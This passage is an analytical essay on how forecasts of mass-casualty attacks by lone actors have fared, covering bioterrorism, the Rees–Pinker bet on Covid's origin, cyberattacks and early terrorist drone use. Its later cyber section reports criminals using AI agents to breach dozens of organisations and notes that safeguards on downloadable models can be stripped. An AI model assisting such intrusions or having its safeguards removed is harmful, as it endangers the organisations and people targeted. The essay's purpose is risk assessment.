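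Leitenberg's main complaint, like Zanders's about the forecasts after Tokyo, was that analysts were studying their own country's weaknesses instead of what terrorists could do. His example was a 2006 Department of Homeland Security model that ranked 28 biological agents by multiplying the likelihood of an attack by its consequences. The model combined its variables in more than a million ways, but it relied on experts' subjective estimates of the likelihoods. Leitenberg doubted that the experts had much intelligence to base these estimates on, because few if any terrorist groups were working on such weapons.

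He preferred to look at what terrorists had achieved. By his account, no known terrorist group had mastered even elementary microbiology. The commission worried that terrorists would recruit scientists instead of learning the science themselves, and al-Qaeda had tried this. It hired a Pakistani veterinarian, who quit over his pay, and then a Malaysian with a biology degree, who fled when American forces invaded Afghanistan. This suggests that recruiting suitable people is harder than the commission implied, though the invasion cut the second attempt short.

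Leitenberg also thought the warnings themselves were dangerous. In a 1999 message, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make. Warnings about biological terrorism thus appear to have encouraged at least one group to try it, although Allison's warnings about nuclear terrorism may have helped to prevent such an attack.

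Leitenberg's critics usually reply that the rarity of attacks is not reassuring when a single successful one could be very large. The commission made a similar argument when it wrote that a threat is no less real for being hard to quantify. The reply is sound, though limited, because years without a major attack are weak evidence against a small risk, just as they are for nuclear terrorism. If the risk of a major biological attack were 1 percent a year, the chance of 25 years without one would be 78 percent.

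It does not justify the commission's own forecast, which was of a large risk. An even chance over five years is about 13 percent a year. If the risk had stayed at that level, the chance of reaching December 2026 without an attack would have been about 8 percent. If the risk had grown, as the commission believed it was doing, the chance would have been even lower.

The reply's case for alarm about smaller risks depends on how bad the attack would be. Leitenberg compared bioterrorism with infections caught in American hospitals, which were killing an estimated 99,000 people a year. The commission's imaginary anthrax attack killed 13,000 people, so a 1 percent annual chance of it comes to an average of 130 deaths a year. At the same odds, an attack would have to kill about ten million people to match the hospital infections.

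Anthrax is unlikely to do that because it does not spread from person to person. The reply is much stronger for a contagious disease that could kill millions, but the record contains almost no evidence about attacks with such diseases. Ackerman and Jacome found no evidence that any terrorist had ever carried out a mass-casualty attack with a contagious agent.

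## Martin Rees's wager on a biological catastrophe by 2020

In 2002, Martin Rees posted a prediction on Long Bets, a website where people stake money for charity on events at least two years away. He predicted that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than December 31, 2020. Rees defined bioerror as an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack (quoted in Ostertag, *All We Have Is Each Other*).

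The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017. The stake was $400, not the $1,000 Rees had mentioned in his 2003 book. According to Hennessy's *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet*, the book also worded the bet differently, saying the event would have "killed a million people". The Long Bets terms used "casualties", which is an easier threshold to meet because they said the count should ideally include people who needed hospital treatment.

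Rees did not state a probability, and one cannot be inferred from the stake. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), which he and Pinker wrote for the New Statesman, Rees says he fervently hoped to lose.

### The two arguments

Rees gave his reasons on the Long Bets page, and Ridley, a science writer and friend of both men, quotes them in full. Rees argued that biotechnology was advancing so quickly that by 2020 there would be "thousands – even millions – of people" able to cause a catastrophic biological disaster. He worried about organised terrorists as well as "individual weirdos" who thought like the designers of computer viruses. He expected regulation to be about as effective as the drug laws.

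The comparison with computer virus writers explains why someone might attempt a biological attack better than it explains how they could carry one out. Someone writing a computer virus can test it on a home computer, copy it for free and try again the next day. Living organisms are much harder to work with, as Aum Shinrikyo's biologists found.

Pinker replied in part that people overrate such dangers because a disaster they can imagine seems probable to them, and because "pessimists are seen as serious and responsible, optimists as complacent and naive". He listed doomsday predictions that had come to nothing, including nuclear war between the superpowers, the population bomb and the Y2K computer bug. He also argued that successful bioterrorism had been rare. The only cases he knew of were the Rajneeshees' food poisonings and the anthrax letters, and he put the deaths from a leak of Soviet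 anthrax at 66. He thought that few people want senseless destruction, that fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a disease, and that complicated plots tend to go wrong.

The list of failed alarms is the weakest of these arguments. Pinker chose the examples, and the Y2K bug may have done little harm partly because programmers had spent years fixing it. His base rate is better evidence about attacks than about accidents, since human error may already have caused a pandemic. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 closely resembled strains from the 1950s, so many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

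Pinker's point that few people are both capable and willing is stronger, and it bears most directly on lone actors. Rees answered that a few extreme events account for most of the risk, so even one success is too many if the damage spreads. That is a good reason to take precautions, but it gives little reason to expect the catastrophe by 2020.

### Garage biology and the "millions"

Rees claimed that thousands or even millions of people would have the ability to cause a catastrophe by 2020, and that a catastrophe would happen. The bet tested only the second claim.

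The absence of an attack says surprisingly little about ability. Suppose that a million people had the means throughout 2020, and that each had a probability *q* of carrying out a successful attack that year, independently of the others. The chance of no attack would be

$$(1-q)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-1{,}000{,}000\,q}$$

The chance of a quiet year falls below 5 percent only if *q* is more than about three in a million. People who would try to kill strangers on a vast scale, and succeed, are probably rarer than that. So a quiet year is compatible even with Rees's higher figure, and testing his claim about ability requires evidence of what people could do.

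Most of that evidence concerns professionals. Rees and Pinker note in their article that sequencing a human genome once took a $3 billion international project and now costs less than $1,000. But sequencing is only reading DNA, and making it cheaper does not give anyone the practical skill to grow and handle a dangerous organism. In the article's most alarming examples, professional research groups made a bird flu virus more transmissible in 2011 and synthesized an extinct horsepox virus, which was reported in 2018.

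"Thousands" is defensible if it means professionals and includes accidents. According to the article, many hundreds of laboratories study and modify dangerous pathogens. Thousands of scientists had already gained authorised access to such pathogens through the growth of American biodefence after the anthrax letters. Authorisation does not prove that a person could cause a catastrophe, but some thousands of people worldwide could plausibly have done so, if only by mistake.

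The figure of "millions" could be right only if the ability spread well beyond the profession. Some people expected biology to become a hobby, and they mostly welcomed the prospect. Rob Carlson, a physicist who had moved into biotechnology, announced in Wired in 2005 that the era of garage biology had arrived. Two years later the physicist Freeman Dyson predicted that biotechnology would enter ordinary homes over the fifty years to 2057, as computers had over the previous fifty, with genetic-engineering kits for gardeners and games for children.

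Carlson was right that amateurs would take up biology, but few of them worked solely in their garages. In 2013, Daniel Grushkin, Todd Kuiken and Piers Millett surveyed 305 amateur biologists for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. Only 8 percent worked exclusively at home, and the rest used shared spaces, such as community laboratories, at least some of the time. Grushkin and his colleagues counted the belief that amateurs could unleash a deadly epidemic among the myths about the hobby.

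The survey is reassuring about typical hobbyists but provides little evidence about exceptional ones, since a person planning an attack would be unlikely to fill in a questionnaire. It also came seven years before Rees's deadline. Still, if millions of people had been acquiring dangerous skills outside institutions, a survey of the most enthusiastic amateurs should have found some sign of it. Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris similarly argued in 2014 that synthetic biology still depended heavily on tacit knowledge and had not become easy for outsiders.

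Strictly, this claim cannot be scored, because Rees never defined the capability or explained how to count the people who had it. The available evidence supports an estimate of thousands of professionals, with no sign that millions of people had the capability.

### A pandemic of disputed origin

Covid-19 easily exceeded the bet's threshold. By Ridley's figures, it had caused at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. But Rees had excluded natural pandemics, and Pinker would not have accepted the bet otherwise. Rees would win if the virus had escaped from a laboratory, because that would be bioerror, and Pinker would win if it had passed to people from animals with no laboratory involved.

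The bet's terms specified whose casualty figures to use, but not who would decide what had caused the casualties. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought COVID-19 had a natural origin. But the two men agreed at once to wait before settling it, because they could not dismiss the possibility that an altered virus had leaked from the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

Ridley, who favours the laboratory explanation, wrote that Covid-19 was exactly what Rees had predicted. A laboratory accident may fit Rees's category of bioerror, but it doesn't fit his "individual weirdos", because the Wuhan institute is a professional research organisation, not a fanatic, an amateur or a lone actor. Neither of the two leading explanations involves an individual attacker, so if Rees had bet only that an individual would deliberately cause a million casualties, his forecast would have failed by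 its deadline.

### How Pinker won

In *Betting men*, a letter to The Spectator, Pinker (2024) admitted that the original bet was "too-vague-to-settle". He and Rees therefore borrowed a question from the forecasting site Metaculus. They agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if at least two of 11 listed public health agencies had stated by the end of 2024 that Covid-19 more likely than not began with a laboratory leak.

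The agencies had little reason to make such a claim. Ridley went through the list in December 2024 and found that most had expressed no view. He thought the Chinese agency and the World Health Organization (WHO) would never blame a Chinese laboratory, and Public Health England no longer existed. On Metaculus, 588 forecasters had together put the chance of a Yes at 1 percent for the question *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim*. It resolved as No, and Pinker won on the agreed terms.

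Yet Pinker had told Ridley that he put the probability of a laboratory leak at about 60 percent, and Rees also thought a leak was the more likely explanation. Both therefore thought Rees had probably been right about the event, but the rule they had adopted made Pinker almost certain to win. Pinker wrote that his victory did not resolve the scientific question. It is very weak evidence on that question, because the agencies would probably have stayed silent whichever explanation was true.

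Other official bodies have been more willing to state a view, but they disagree. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence. Fortune (2025) reported that this judgement came from a new analysis of existing intelligence, not new evidence, and that the agency still considered both origins plausible. The CIA was not on the list of 11, so its judgement could not have changed the result. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory origin as fact.

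In June 2025, after more than three years of work, the 27 members of the WHO's expert group found instead that the weight of available evidence suggested the virus had passed from animals to people (WHO 2025). China had not supplied the early genetic sequences or the information about Wuhan's laboratories that the WHO had requested, and the organisation's director-general said that all hypotheses had to remain open. Health Policy Watch reported that the group's chair called the origin inconclusive until more data arrived.

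The argument has continued in 2026. In June the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence said in *Press Releases 2026* (2026) that research at the Wuhan institute was "widely viewed" as the source of an unintentional leak. The office also released documents that it said showed the health official Anthony Fauci manipulating intelligence assessments of the virus's origin, but Lawfare examined them and found that they did not prove this. In November a retired CIA officer was still disputing the office's reasons for withholding other records, according to Kamb (2026), in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*.

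As of December 2026, Pinker has won the bet as the two men amended it. The original prediction had a clear enough date and casualty threshold, but it cannot be scored because there is no agreed account of how the pandemic began.

### A bet that would test the claim about individuals

Forecasters can avoid part of this trouble by asking what an institution will say, but they also have to specify how firmly it must say it. Metaculus' *Will any body of the US federal government conclude that COVID-19 originated* (2021), which concerned a laboratory origin in Hubei, resolved as "Ambiguous". The word "conclude" does not specify whether a tentative judgement is enough. Metaculus' *By 2025, will a majority of US Intelligence Community organizations support* (2021) required a majority of a known set of agencies to favour the laboratory hypothesis over a natural origin. This made it easier to resolve,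 and it resolved as No. But like the question that Rees and Pinker borrowed, it measured official opinion rather than the origin itself.

A bet on Rees's worry about individuals could have read:

> By December 31, 2020, one person, or a group of no more than nine, will deliberately release a biological agent without direction or help from any larger organisation. Nobody involved will have had professional access to such agents. At least 100 people will die or need hospital treatment within six months. Three judges, named in advance, will decide by the end of 2022 whether all this more likely than not happened. If no two of them agree, the bet is void.

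Covid-19 would not satisfy this bet, whether it had a natural origin or came from an accident at a professional laboratory. A repeat of the best-known earlier attacks would not satisfy it either, because the Rajneeshees were an organisation, and the anthrax letters harmed too few people and probably came from an insider.

Because the bet set a threshold of a million casualties, Rees would have lost even if amateurs had made hundreds of people ill every year, though that would have been strong evidence that he was right about the spread of the ability to cause biological harm. Forecasters could learn more by giving separate probabilities for 10, 100 and 10,000 casualties.

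The judges could also give a probability instead of a verdict, and the bettors could divide the money in proportion. If independent judges had reached Pinker's figure of 60 percent for a laboratory leak, $240 of the $400 would have gone to Rees's charity and $160 to Pinker's. This split would have reflected the evidence better than giving all of it to one side because health agencies had kept quiet.

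Even this bet would not test whether millions of people were able to carry out an attack, since those who could may never try. Testing that claim would require a bet on a direct measurement, such as the share of untrained volunteers who can complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks under supervision.

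## Cyberattacks by individuals, from teenage hackers to AI agents

Computer virus writers had been causing trouble for years before Martin Rees used them as a comparison. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program that disabled about 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of those on the internet. He seems to have meant no harm, and a court gave him probation, community service and a fine of about $10,000. Forecasts about lone attackers with computers therefore started from a real case, unlike the early forecasts about home-made atomic bombs.

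### The keyboard and the bomb

Two years later, a committee of 16 experts released the best known of these forecasts, the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991). The committee wrote that a modern thief could steal more with a computer than with a gun, and that a future terrorist might be able to "do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb". The Los Angeles Times' *Experts Call for Better Computer Security* (1990) reported that the committee had found American industry virtually oblivious to the danger. The committee knew of no successful, systematic attack on critical computer systems, but the same newspaper's *Panel Fears 'Major Computer Disaster'* quoted its warning that "our luck will soon run out".

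The Journal of Information Warfare's profile *Winn Schwartau* credits the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" to Schwartau, a security writer who used it in testimony to Congress in 1991. Others soon applied it to individuals, although the comparison suggests a surprise attack by a foreign power. Ronald Gove, who worked for a defence contractor, said in 1995 that such an attack required only "a PC, a modem, a little skill and a lot of patience", according to a collection of old predictions at Elon University. In May 1998 seven members of L0pht, a Boston hacker group, testified at a U.S. Senate hearing that a small group of skilled hackers with enough resources could shut down communications and utilities and destabilise financial markets.

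John Deutch, the director of the CIA, made a more careful prediction, which was vague but correct. He told senators in June 1996 that he did not know whether an electronic Pearl Harbor would come, but he predicted "some very, very large and uncomfortable incidents" (Air Force Magazine, 1996).

Some specialists were sceptical from early on. George Smith, who edited a computer security newsletter, argued in *An Electronic Pearl Harbor? Not Likely*, a 1998 article in Issues in Science and Technology, that the government had little good evidence for the danger and that the menacing scenarios had not happened. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told a House of Representatives panel in 2000 that an attack should count as cyberterrorism only if it did violence to people or property, or at least enough harm to cause fear. She knew of almost no attacks that met that standard.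 After the September 11 attacks in 2001, she wrote that hijacked vehicles, truck bombs and biological weapons still seemed a greater threat than cyberterrorism for the time being.

Denning also cited a 1999 study from the Naval Postgraduate School, which estimated that a terrorist group starting from nothing would need six to ten years to become capable of coordinated attacks causing mass disruption. No terrorist group is known to have managed it in the 27 years since. The study, though sceptical, may still have overestimated terrorists' ability, unless no group tried for long enough.

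In 2003 James Lewis, a former Clinton administration technology official, pointed out that there had been more than 1,800 international terrorist attacks, but no big headlines about cyberterrorism, since he first saw the phrase "digital Pearl Harbor" in 1995 (Government Executive, *Computer security officials discount chances of 'digital Pearl Harbor'*). His comparison is better evidence about what terrorists choose to do than about what a hacker could do, because very few hackers are terrorists.

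By then the National Research Council, which had once compared the keyboard with the bomb, had changed its emphasis. The physicist Lewis Branscomb, who helped lead the council's study *Making the Nation Safer* (2002), explained its main worries in CIO Insight's *Expert Voice*. One was that terrorists would use a cyberattack to worsen a conventional bombing and hamper the response to it.

Most of these forecasts conflated two predictions: that individuals would acquire powerful tools for attacking computers, and that somebody would use them to kill many people or cause a lasting collapse of essential services. The evidence for the two predictions is very different.

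### Powerful tools in few hands

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into more than 500 military, government and private computer systems. Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre called it the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had yet seen, and some officials suspected Iraq. The investigation, code-named Solar Sunrise, led to two California high-school students and an 18-year-old Israeli, Ehud Tenenbaum, who had been advising them. The intruders apparently took no classified information, and the two Americans received probation.

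Two years later Michael Calce, a 15-year-old from a suburb of Montreal, made the websites of Yahoo, eBay, Amazon and CNN unavailable for hours at a time. A market research firm put the cost at $1.2 billion, but most of that was a fall in share prices. The prosecutor reportedly put it at about $7.5 million in court. Estimates of losses from cyberattacks often vary this much, so comparing attacks by cost is rough at best. Calce was sentenced to eight months in youth custody.

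In May 2000, Onel de Guzman, a student in the Philippines, released the "ILOVEYOU" virus, which reached tens of millions of computers. It was probably the most expensive cyberattack by one person, with damage estimates as high as $10 billion, mostly for lost working time and repairs. Prosecutors had to drop the case because the Philippines had no law against what he had done. De Guzman later said he had only wanted other people's passwords because he could not afford internet access.

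In 2016 three Americans in their late teens and early twenties built Mirai, a network of hundreds of thousands of hijacked cameras, routers and other household devices. They had been involved in a rivalry between businesses that hosted the video game *Minecraft*. After one of them published the code, other people made their own versions, and in October 2016 an attack using one of these versions cut off many Americans from Twitter, Netflix and other sites for much of a day. One of the people responsible was a minor at the time of the attack and pleaded guilty in 2020. Mirai's three creators helped the FBI with other cases, received probation and had to pay $127,000.

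The prediction that individuals would gain powerful tools therefore came true within ten years of *Computers at Risk*, long before capable AI models could help anyone. Young hackers still do this kind of damage. In September 2026 a US court sentenced Cameron Wagenius, a 22-year-old former soldier, to 70 months in prison for conspiring to steal data from telecommunications companies and extort them. He must repay $294,978, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Soldier Sentenced for Hacking and Extortion Scheme* (2026).

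### Why the tools spread

Mirai took skill to write, but once the code was public, anyone could copy it for free, and those who did needed to understand only part of it. By contrast, someone who copies a published nuclear bomb design still has to obtain the uranium.

Hackers can also practise cheaply and in private, whereas Aum Shinrikyo had to practise with real poisons and live organisms. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, gives some idea of the cost. AISI tested AI models on a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps and, by its estimate, would take a human expert about 20 hours. One attempt cost about $85 with either of two leading models and $1.19 with another model that did not get as far.

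And failure seldom ends the attempt. A hacker who cannot get into one company can try the next one the same evening, usually without anybody coming to the door. Suppose the chance of success is only 1 percent for each target. After 300 targets, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

The calculation treats the attempts as independent, which is not quite true, but it explains how people of modest ability can successfully attack many victims. It applies only to attackers who do not mind whom they hit, because someone who wants to disable one particular power station gets no benefit from the weakness of 299 other organisations.

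Software companies can copy fixes as easily as hackers copy tools. Once a company has fixed a weakness, it can send the fix to millions of machines, and tools that rely on that weakness then work only on machines whose owners have not installed it. This is probably one reason easily copied tools have produced a great deal of crime but no lasting collapse.

### Deaths and physical damage

No cyberattack is publicly known to have killed 100 people. Governments and criminal businesses carried out the most destructive ones. NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released against Ukraine in June 2017, spread around the world and stopped work at companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The US government estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. A month earlier, the WannaCry attack, which Britain and the United States blamed on North Korea, led the British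 health service to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments.

Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is mostly used by organised gangs that divide the work among specialists. Ransomware attacks on hospitals are the most likely way for hackers to have caused deaths, but this is hard to prove in any one case. In September 2020 a 78-year-old woman died after an attack on a hospital in Düsseldorf forced her ambulance to take her to another city. German prosecutors considered a homicide charge but concluded that she would probably have died anyway. After a 2024 attack on a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, one hospital trust found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death.

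Statistics suggest that there have been more deaths. Health economists at the University of Minnesota compared patients who were in American hospitals during ransomware attacks with similar patients at other times. They estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 people covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, from 2016 to 2021. The estimate leaves out younger patients and the years since, so the full toll could be several times larger. But the estimate covers dozens of attacks, and none is known to have come near the threshold for a mass-casualty attack on its own.

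Cyberattacks that break or stop machinery are rarer still, and the best-known cases involved governments. Stuxnet, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for up to six hours. The United States later identified the hackers as Russian military officers.

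Individuals have caused physical harm through computer systems on a small scale. In 2000 Vitek Boden, an Australian who had worked for the firm that installed a sewage control system in Queensland, used the system to spill about 800,000 litres of raw sewage. He was a former insider with a grudge. A 14-year-old boy in the Polish city of Łódź is a better example of what an outsider can do. In 2008 he interfered with the city's tram network, derailing four trams and injuring 12 people. His case suggests that lone attackers can sometimes injure strangers through a computer system, and that such cases are rare partly because few people want to do this.

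Ability matters too. Offices run much the same software, but each power station or chemical works has its own combination of equipment, and an attacker has to understand the physical process as well as the computers. That takes tacit knowledge, which is why Boden's old job was so useful to him. Few people have access to a replica refinery where they could practise in private. Plants also have mechanical safety devices and staff who can take over by hand, as the Ukrainian engineers did when they drove out to substations to restore the power. It is easier for criminals to make money by stealing data, and for terrorists to kill people with guns or bombs.

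It is hard to say how much of the record each of these explains, because the obstacles probably discourage some attempts and defeat others.

The prediction of mass death or lasting collapse had no deadline, so strictly it cannot be scored. But nobody has fulfilled it in 35 years, not even governments with thousands of trained staff. The sceptics have so far been right about deaths, but they look less right about financial damage, since ILOVEYOU and NotPetya may each have cost more than almost any terrorist bombing.

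### One person with many agents

Since 2025, companies that sell AI models have reported that customers use them for hacking, often with AI agents, which are programs that let a model carry out a long series of steps with little supervision. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a criminal who used its Claude Code tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, and that Anthropic had concluded a single user could now operate like a whole criminal team. Anthropic did not report how much, if anything, the victims paid.

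That November, the company described a largely automated spying campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group. According to Dave Smith (2025) in Fortune, it also predicted that "less experienced and resourced groups" could now potentially carry out large attacks of this kind. In its September 2026 report, also titled *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, the company wrote that this largely automated way of working had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated. One French-speaking activist, apparently acting alone, had targeted European political parties, news organisations and think tanks, and taken about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

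If a forecaster is to mark its own forecast, it helps to have evidence from elsewhere, and there is a good deal from 2026:

| Reported | Attacker | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| February | A criminal of little skill | More than 600 corporate firewalls in 55 countries, in 39 days |
| June | A novice in Addis Ababa | 14 organisations |
| July | A 15-year-old in Japan (arrested) | About 46,800 streaming subscriptions cancelled |
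| July | An 18-year-old in Japan (arrested) | An internet café chain with 7.24 million affected users |
| October | A Chinese-speaking hacker | More than 100 companies' websites |
| November | One to three people in Taiwan | Taipei's ambulance records, and data from organisations in three countries |

Frank on Fraud's *Hacker With No Skills Used AI To Break Into 600 Companies* relays the February case from Amazon's security team. Its title goes further than Amazon did, since the blog quotes Amazon as saying "low-skill criminals". The two Japanese suspects allegedly used ChatGPT, according to The Tokyo Reporter's *Saitama boy, 15, used ChatGPT to hack Bandai anime streaming site* (2026) and *Tokyo teen accused of using ChatGPT in cyberattack* (2026). The exact number of cancelled subscriptions is from Tuoi Tre News' *Japanese boy arrested for booting users off streaming service* (2026). Calce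 was also 15 and did not use AI, so the suspects' ages are not evidence that AI has changed much.

The October case is more telling because researchers estimated its cost. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) gives their estimate as about $5,000 for the whole campaign. There were more than 100 victims, so the cost was at most $50 per victim, the figure in the headline of IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026). A "script kiddie" is a beginner who runs other people's tools.

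It is often unclear how many people were involved in an attack. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) attributed the Taipei theft to a single attacker. But Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) reported that investigators had identified three suspects and detained two, which would make the attacker a small cell with a network of 12 AI agents. Investigators suspect that the thieves sold the data to funeral homes. Anthropic's September report describes a group, including two Chinese undergraduates, that targeted about fifty organisations. The group may not have been independent, because it also gathered material that matched the priorities of state intelligence.

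A bigger difficulty is that Anthropic selected the cases, which it states are the most notable it has found and are not typical. In a separate analysis, Anthropic counted 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. One person can open several accounts, and the company sees only its own customers, so this figure is not a count of attackers or a rate. The misuse reports are good evidence that one person can now attack dozens of organisations in weeks, but they cannot establish how many people do so or what the same people would have managed without AI.

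*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) tried to estimate that difference. It modelled nine attack scenarios, multiplying the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage from each success. This is much like Bostrom's calculation, with damage added. Nine security experts estimated the effect of AI for one scenario, and language models simulating experts supplied most of the other figures. In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the 2025 level raised the expected harm.

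Murray and colleagues advise against relying on their exact numbers, and AI models have improved a lot since. Their most surprising finding, that AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, may hold up better. It fits poorly with the popular view, summarised in CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, that AI has removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers over lone criminals.

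The September cases support a weaker version of that account. The activist took 140,000 records, which is a lot for one person. But over a similar period, a Russian espionage group that also used Claude took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency and targeted more than 20 organisations, including defence and intelligence bodies. Individuals seem to be catching up with such groups in the number of victims and the volume of data, but there is less evidence so far that they can break into the systems governments guard most closely.

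AI does not make up for every lack of experience either. Agents did most of the work of breaking in for the Addis Ababa novice, who still had not learned to hide. Security researchers recovered all of the novice's working files, and the logs showed who and where the novice was, according to TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*.

The documented harm in all these cases is stolen data, extortion and disrupted services, and none is known to have killed anyone. The suspects in the Taipei case targeted an emergency service, apparently to make money from its records. AI has so far added to the evidence that powerful tools reach lone actors, a prediction that had already held, but not to the evidence that lone actors will use them to cause mass death.

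### How far downloadable models lag behind

Anthropic could ban those 832 accounts because its models are closed, meaning customers use them through the company's computers. Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone can then run a private copy. AISI points out that users can remove such a model's safeguards, nobody can monitor how they use it, and the developer can never recall the copies. The Chinese company Z.ai acknowledged this about its model GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

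On October 16, 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best downloadable models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. The estimate, listed on its *Open-weight models* page, is based on GLM-5.3, the best downloadable model on its index of cyber tests. AISI had found a lag of four to seven months in July, using the earlier GLM-5.2, and of six to ten months for models released during most of 2025.

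The two estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the gap widened between July and October. AISI itself estimated a gap of four months on short exercises and nearly seven on the simulated company network, where GLM-5.2 stalled after about 11 of the 32 steps. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, though probably the best downloadable model when it came out.

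A six-month lag matters more when the leading models are improving quickly. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures whether downloadable models would repeat those jumps on the same schedule. If they do, the public should be able to download a model of that standard around the end of 2026. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, seemed to assume something similar in June, when they told organisations to prepare. Tom Uren (2026), writing in Lawfare, inferred that the agencies believed powerful hacking abilities could no longer be limited to well-meaning people.

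Defenders can download the same models as attackers. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards stopped American models from helping, and Z.ai has offered to scan open-source software for flaws. Until downloadable models catch up with the better ones, defenders can also use the better ones to find weaknesses first, if the developers give them access.

They then have to get the repairs installed, which may be the slowest part. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used public security fixes to produce working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes had not yet reached users. Browsers usually update themselves within days or weeks, but hospitals and factories often run equipment for years without updating it, so a six-month head start may be worth very little to them.

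## Drones in the hands of groups and individuals

Unlike hacking tools, which people can copy for free, small drones have spread because people can buy them. In January 2013 the Chinese company DJI began selling the Phantom, a four-rotor drone that a beginner could fly with little setup. The first forecasts about terrorist drones came before that, and most were about people who would have to build an aircraft, convert one or get one from a government.

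### Forecasts made before 2013

Aum Shinrikyo was apparently the first terrorist group to try to turn a drone into a weapon. In 1993, while planning to kill a rival leader, it experimented with releasing sarin from a remote-control helicopter, but it never used the helicopter in an attack. By 2002 Louis Mizell, a former US intelligence officer, had counted 43 cases in which terrorists had threatened, developed or used remote-control delivery systems. Such lists need to be read with care. In *Remotely Piloted Innovation*, a history of terrorists' use of drones written for the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, Rassler (2016) found that several well-known cases either never happened or had too little evidence behind them, including a rumoured al-Qaeda plot against the 2001 G8 summit in Genoa.

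Eugene Miasnikov, a Russian arms-control researcher, published one of the first full studies of drone terrorism, *Threat of Terrorism Using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, in 2004, with an English version in 2005. He wrote that nobody had yet reported a terrorist attack with a drone, and that preparing one would be much harder than preparing a car bomb. He still concluded that the threat was real and would grow because the technology was becoming cheaper and easier to get, though he gave no date. Somebody in the Russian police took him seriously. According to a copy of a 2008 order that hobbyists posted online, one regional branch of the interior ministry told its officers to look for suspects through model-aircraft clubs, but Miasnikov never learned whether this helped.

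At about the same time, the American missile specialist Dennis Gormley was more cautious. His *Unmanned Air Vehicles as Terror Weapons* called the danger a "low-probability, but high-consequence threat, at present", mainly because it is hard to make all the parts of such a project work together. A New Zealand engineer had announced that he was building a cruise missile in his garage for under $5,000, and the government stopped him before he could test it. Gormley doubted that it would have worked, because buying every component doesn't give a person the tacit knowledge needed to combine them. He thought a terrorist group would need at least two years and some outside help to produce an aircraft that flew itself reliably. He also warned that the technology was changing fast enough to make his assessment out of date.

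In 2008 Brian Jackson and colleagues at the RAND Corporation compared drones and cruise missiles with other weapons a terrorist might choose, such as car bombs and mortars. Drones had some appeal because they could cross borders and fences, but the researchers found that they did "not appear to have major advantages" over other ways of attacking similar targets. They called drones a "niche threat" that terrorists would pursue only occasionally. SpaceNews reported that RAND expected most attackers to choose other weapons, which were cheaper and could reach plenty of poorly defended targets in the United States.

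A later RAND paper, *Armed and Dangerous?*, covered armed drones of all sizes, mainly those held by governments. It described them as "rarely transformative" and their mass use by adversaries as unlikely, according to Shephard Media's *Threat of armed UAV proliferation questioned*.

### Islamic State's bombing campaign

In August 2014 Islamic State posted footage of a Syrian air base filmed from a DJI Phantom drone, 19 months after that model went on sale. For the next two years the group used drones mostly for scouting and propaganda. In October 2016 Kurdish fighters shot down one of its drones, which exploded when they went to inspect it, killing two of them and seriously injuring two French soldiers. Rassler describes this as the first confirmed case in which a terrorist group's armed drone contributed to deaths. Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group, had reportedly dropped two small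 bombs from a drone in Syria in August 2016.

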